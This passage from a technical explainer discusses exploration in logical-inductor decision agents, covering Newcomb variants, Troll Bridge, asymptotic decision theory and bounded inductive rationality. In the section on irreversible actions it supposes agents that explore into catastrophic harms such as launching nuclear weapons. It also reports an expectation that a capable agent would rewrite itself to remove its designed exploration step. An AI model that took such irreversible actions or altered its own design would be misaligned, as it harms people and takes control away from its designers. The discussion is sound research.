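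The same method produces a suitable f. Its first value can be any step in A after the first day. Given f(n), the next value f(n+1) is the first later step m in A for which a search of at most m computing steps confirms that the deductive process has settled step f(n) by day m. Such an m always exists, because the deductive process settles every step and a long enough search confirms this. Computing f(n+1) takes time polynomial in f(n+1), because no search takes more than f(n+1) computing steps. The resulting set B is efficiently computable, so the weighted schedule covers it.

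The extra assumption therefore holds automatically for sets that a program can pick out efficiently, as long as every result eventually arrives. In the standard setting every result does arrive, because a computation that finishes determines whether the agent explores, and a deductive process that eventually lists every theorem of Peano arithmetic will eventually prove the outcome. The assumption would fail if the deductive process never settled some of the steps, for instance because exploring depended on an outside event that nobody reported to it.

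This reconstruction doesn't cover an enforcer that picks its days based on price. To handle one, the schedule's list would have to include weightings generable from the market. Diffractor set aside the "finicky details" of fractional weights in the original attempt, and they don't appear in the later comment.

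## What endless exploration does and does not teach

An agent can take the $10 bill infinitely often and still misjudge it. The enforcer trader bets that the 10 is worthless, so it loses money each time the agent takes the 10. But infinitely many losses need not bankrupt the trader. If it lost $1, then 50 cents, then 25 cents and so on, it would never lose more than $2 total.

A trader with a fixed stake on the other side prevents this. Suppose it buys a conditional contract that pays $1 if the utility of taking the 10 exceeds 0.5, but only when the contract costs less than 90 cents. It trades on spaced-out steps and waits for each result before buying again, so it always risks less than a dollar. If the agent takes the 5, the contract is void. If the agent takes the 10, the trader gains at least 10 cents, however rare exploration has become. If this happened infinitely often, the trader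 would exploit the market, so it can buy the contract for less than 90 cents on only finitely many steps where the agent takes the 10.

Endless exploration corrects the market's estimate only on days when the agent takes the 10. The correction carries over to other days only to the extent that traders can't predict when the agent will explore.

Conditional estimates are also less reliable for rare actions, because a conditional probability is one price divided by another. Suppose "A = 10" and "A = 10 and U = 1" should have the same price, but the first costs a tenth of a cent and the second costs half that. The error is only a twentieth of a cent, but it makes the conditional probability 0.5 instead of 1. If "A = 10" cost 50 cents, the same error would make it 0.999. Diffractor (2018), in *Musings on Exploration*, cites a general theorem of this kind about estimators with limited computing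 time. When the exploration rate falls to zero, the conditional estimates become accurate only if the errors in the prices shrink faster than the rate does.

### A reward for being predictable

Even perfectly accurate estimates can lead the agent to the wrong choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Researchers still use the problem to compare learning agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it as a case where maximising expected utility conflicts with taking an option that is better whatever the closed box contains.

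Garrabrant built a version in which the agent's own market is the predictor. The utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent gets a little more for taking the 10, but much more if the market predicts that it will take the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105, while one that reliably took the 10 would get only 0.010.

The exploring agent ends up near 0.010. With an exploration rate of 1%, its experience looks like this:

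| What the agent usually does | Price of "A = 5" | Utility when it takes the 5 | Utility when it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Takes the 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

In both rows the 10 brings 0.005 more than the 5. The market sets its price without information about whether the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change that price. An agent that usually takes the 5 therefore learns that the 10 brings more, and switches. Once it has switched, its occasional 5s do badly because the market didn't expect them. These estimates are correct for actions the market doesn't expect, and no enforcer is distorting them, but the agent needed estimates for actions the market does expect.

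Neither the exploration rate nor the proof that exploration continues changes this. Reducing the rate to zero even leaves the agent slightly worse off, since the price of "A = 5" falls from 0.01 to zero and the utility of taking the 10 falls from 0.011 to 0.010.

A stronger predictor would change the result. Garrabrant notes that a predictor able to foresee the explorations would reward exploring the 5 and punish exploring the 10. The agent would then see 0.105 for the 5 and 0.010 for the 10.

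The same fault appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating with an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee an exploratory defection, so it cooperates, and the agent gains by defecting. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and cooperation breaks down. The agent never connects the breakdown with its own choice, because each exploratory defection was independent of what the opponent did.

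### Exploring where others can see it

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski (2017) proposed making the agent's exploration predictable to its environment. If the agent explored by a simple, public rule, it would learn what happens when it reliably takes an action.

But the agent's own inductor could also predict a simple rule, and its estimates for the other actions would again be unreliable. There is also a problem in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player that predictably cooperates invites the opponent to defect. The agent would therefore probably learn to defect.

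To deal with games, Demski suggests exploring policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule that turns the agent's prediction of the other player into a probability of cooperating. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other player cooperating. If the opponent can see that it faces NicerBot, it does best by cooperating, and the agent learns that this policy works well.

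Demski also points out that the standard logical-inductor agents would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewder opponent might also defect and hold out for a more generous policy, since it can teach the agent which policies to adopt by choosing when to cooperate.

Demski would let an earlier stage of the market choose the policy, to keep explorations unpredictable to the agent but visible to others. That stage has had less time to compute and can't predict its own explorations, but a later stage can. The agent then follows the chosen policy using the later stage's prices. In Garrabrant's example, the later market would predict an exploratory 5 and price it near $1, so the agent would get about 0.105 and learn that the 5 is better.

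This moves the difficulty to choosing the right stage. A very early market chooses poorly, and a late one makes choices that others can't predict. The policies must also be simple enough for an early market to evaluate, and Demski had no principled way to choose the stage or decide how simple the policies should be. *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post from July 2018, adds the objection that the later stages can predict which actions the agent won't take, so their conditional estimates for those actions are as unreliable as before.

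### A troll that punishes exploration

In the troll bridge problem, the environment can detect exploration and punish it. *Musings on Exploration* gives the agent a utility of 0.5 for not crossing a bridge and 1 for crossing it. If the agent crosses because of its exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the agent starts out believing that crossing is bad. It crosses only when it explores, and each time the bridge blows up. Endless exploration gives it endless evidence that crossing brings 0, so it keeps choosing not to cross and gets 0.5 when it could have had 1. An enforcer betting against crossing would win every bet that settled.

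Diffractor considers this an unfair test because a troll can do the same to almost any learning algorithm. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Some bandit algorithms occasionally choose at random, and the troll can blow up the bridge when they do. Others add a bonus for the information an option might provide, and the troll can blow up the bridge when that bonus is large. A troll could even target a person who thinks, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens."

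Diffractor initially exempted Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that this is also random, and Diffractor agreed that a troll could target it by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the learner's highest-ranked action. Randomised experiments are one of the main ways to learn what causes what, and Diffractor argues that nobody should expect optimal behaviour in a world designed to sabotage such experiments.

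*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents a harder version and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and being blown up is worth −10. The agent is programmed to cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise, it normally chooses the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability clause. The agent is certain of everything its logic can prove. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10".

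1. Suppose X is provable. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. An agent comparing these values stays. If it crosses anyway, it must be because of the zero-probability clause.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does bring −10 and X is true.
4. The agent's logic can follow this argument, so it proves that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X.

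The agent is now certain that crossing leads to disaster, so it stays without weighing the risk. It would refuse to cross even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001 and it thought its logic almost certainly sound.

Experience doesn't fix this. According to Demski, an exploring agent guided by a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting its 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

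Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, agrees that a troll who only punishes exploration is unfair. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can get past that troll if it starts out thinking that crossing is good. In the harder version, the agent's starting beliefs don't matter. It could cross safely by choosing to, but its reasoning rules this out. Diffractor's objection therefore applies to the simple troll but doesn't refute Demski's argument. The agent fails because it treats its own action as evidence, and so takes crossing as a sign that it has gone wrong.

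A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning could be sane, because an agent that has proved its own logic consistent must be inconsistent. A reply compared the agent to a chess player who calls a move insane before working out where it leads, the same mistake as always going left in the cosmic-ray example.

Demski hasn't found a complete solution. An agent that respects its own proofs less strictly might cross the bridge, but then improving its beliefs would make its decisions worse. Demski would prefer an agent whose estimates of an action's consequences agree with conditional probabilities in real situations but aren't computed from them. The two could then differ inside the hypothetical reasoning that produces the proof.

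### Actions that can't be undone

In the settings discussed so far, a bad exploration loses the agent at most one step's utility. *Musings on Exploration* objects that some actions do permanent damage, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting one's own source code with random bits, and that an agent that never stops exploring eventually takes them.

Lowering the exploration rate to zero doesn't prevent this. Suppose the agent has one harmless action and one disastrous one, and explores the disastrous one with an independent probability of 1/n on step n, starting at step 2. The chance that it has avoided disaster through step N is

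1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N.

After a million steps, the chance is one in a million. If the probability were 2⁻ⁿ, the agent would have about a 58% chance of avoiding disaster forever, but an enforcer could also survive that schedule. If explorations are independent, any schedule with an infinite expected number of them makes disaster certain. The proof for logical inductors has the same consequence, since it doesn't depend on the action being safe.

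The standard setting hides this problem because it scores each step separately. Diffractor would have the agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than the temporary loss and believes that no irreversible trap is involved. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and favours simple ones, explores this way. By its own estimate, adding forced exploration would lower its expected utility. Diffractor therefore expects a sufficiently capable agent to rewrite itself to remove its exploration step.

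But AIXI can get stuck too. Diffractor cites a result by Leike and Hutter in which the agent starts out almost certain that any departure from one sequence of actions leads to hell. It never departs from the sequence, so it never finds out otherwise. This is much like being trapped by an enforcer, and forced exploration would fix it. Diffractor's alternative is for the agent to ask a human to choose whenever it suspects a trap. Later it could use indirect evidence, such as small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas.

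Commenters on *Musings on Exploration* disputed several parts of this case. One argued that indirect evidence can't reveal every trap, and that what counts as a trap depends on how one divides uncertainty into possible worlds. Suppose action A has a 70% chance of leading to heaven and a 30% chance of leading to hell, while action B has a 50% chance of each. A is the better choice, but an agent that treats each possible outcome as a separate world and tries to do well in all of them faces a trap. The commenter concluded that designers should aim for an agent that does as well as possible by its own beliefs, since no agent can escape every trap.

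Another commenter suggested that an agent could learn from the explorations of similar but simpler agents, so few agents would take an irreversible action. Diffractor replied that the standard rule still makes each agent explore infinitely often, however much it learns from others.

In another reply, a commenter questioned whether agents would remove their exploration steps. An agent might see that without the step it couldn't reason about the actions it doesn't take, and so decide to keep it. The commenter's strongest example was the chicken rule, which can be useful without ever being triggered. Exploration is useful only if it happens, so the argument for keeping the step is weaker when an action could be fatal.

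### Learning without exploration steps

Asymptotic decision theory uses no exploration steps. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (Diffractor, 2018) describes an agent with a finite list of models of its environment, called embedders. Each embedder is a program that takes a way of choosing as input and outputs the resulting utility. The agent first discards embedders that don't match the utility it receives. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest attainable utility and uses the way of choosing that scores highest in it. If the agent then receives less utility than that embedder predicted, the embedder is less likely to pass the check next time.

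The inductor can learn what an embedder would output for an action the agent avoids, so avoidance alone can't preserve a bad estimate. This also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is too weak to foresee explorations. An exploring agent learns to take both boxes for the extra thousand dollars and misses the million. The asymptotic agent can evaluate the policy of always taking one box, together with the prediction, and gets the million if it learns to use the right embedder.

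The list of embedders has to be finite. Otherwise, an agent receiving electric shocks from a button could always find an embedder in which the next press brings a reward, and it would keep pressing. The theory also assumes that feedback on utility arrives promptly. Diffractor argues that an earlier optimality theorem for the theory is false, and leaves a replacement unproved. Even the partial argument for the replacement needs timely feedback, because a trader's worst plausible losses count until its bets settle, as with the seller of exploration sentences.

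The bounded inductive rationality of Oesterheld and colleagues keeps exploration but ties it to the rewards that hypotheses promise. The theory makes two demands on the agent, which also estimates its own reward in each round:

- **No overestimation.** The agent's average estimate minus its average reward must have a limit superior of at most zero.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. It must follow the hypothesis on a set of test rounds, and the total of rewards minus promises on those rounds must fall to minus infinity along the rounds where the agent rejects it.

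Suppose the agent, choosing between $5 and $10, keeps taking the $5 and estimating its reward at 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 outbids that estimate every time, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields the promised 1, so the hypothesis's total stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 1, and since the agent may not overestimate on average, its average reward must approach 1 too.

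The theory sets no minimum rate of testing. The agent need not test a hypothesis that outbids it only finitely often, and tests of the others can become ever rarer. But infinitely many tests justify rejection only if the shortfalls add up to infinity, as the enforcer's losses had to. Shortfalls of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1, so they aren't enough.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an easily identified option always gives the agent at least a certain reward when taken, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. The agent therefore learns to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor foresees its choices, including its tests. In Garrabrant's version, if the market can't foresee the tests, taking the 5 is sure to bring only 0.005 and taking the 10 is sure to bring 0.010, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of only 0.010.

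The theory doesn't require the agent to randomise, although randomising could limit its regret (the gap between its reward and the best option's). In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the first of two options is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second is worth p/4 more. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking the second earns only 0.25 but with no regret.

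Irreversible actions remain a problem because the theory accounts for only the current round's reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting the maximum reward for pressing a disastrous button, and the agent's own estimate keeps falling short of that maximum, the agent has to test the hypothesis by pressing the button.
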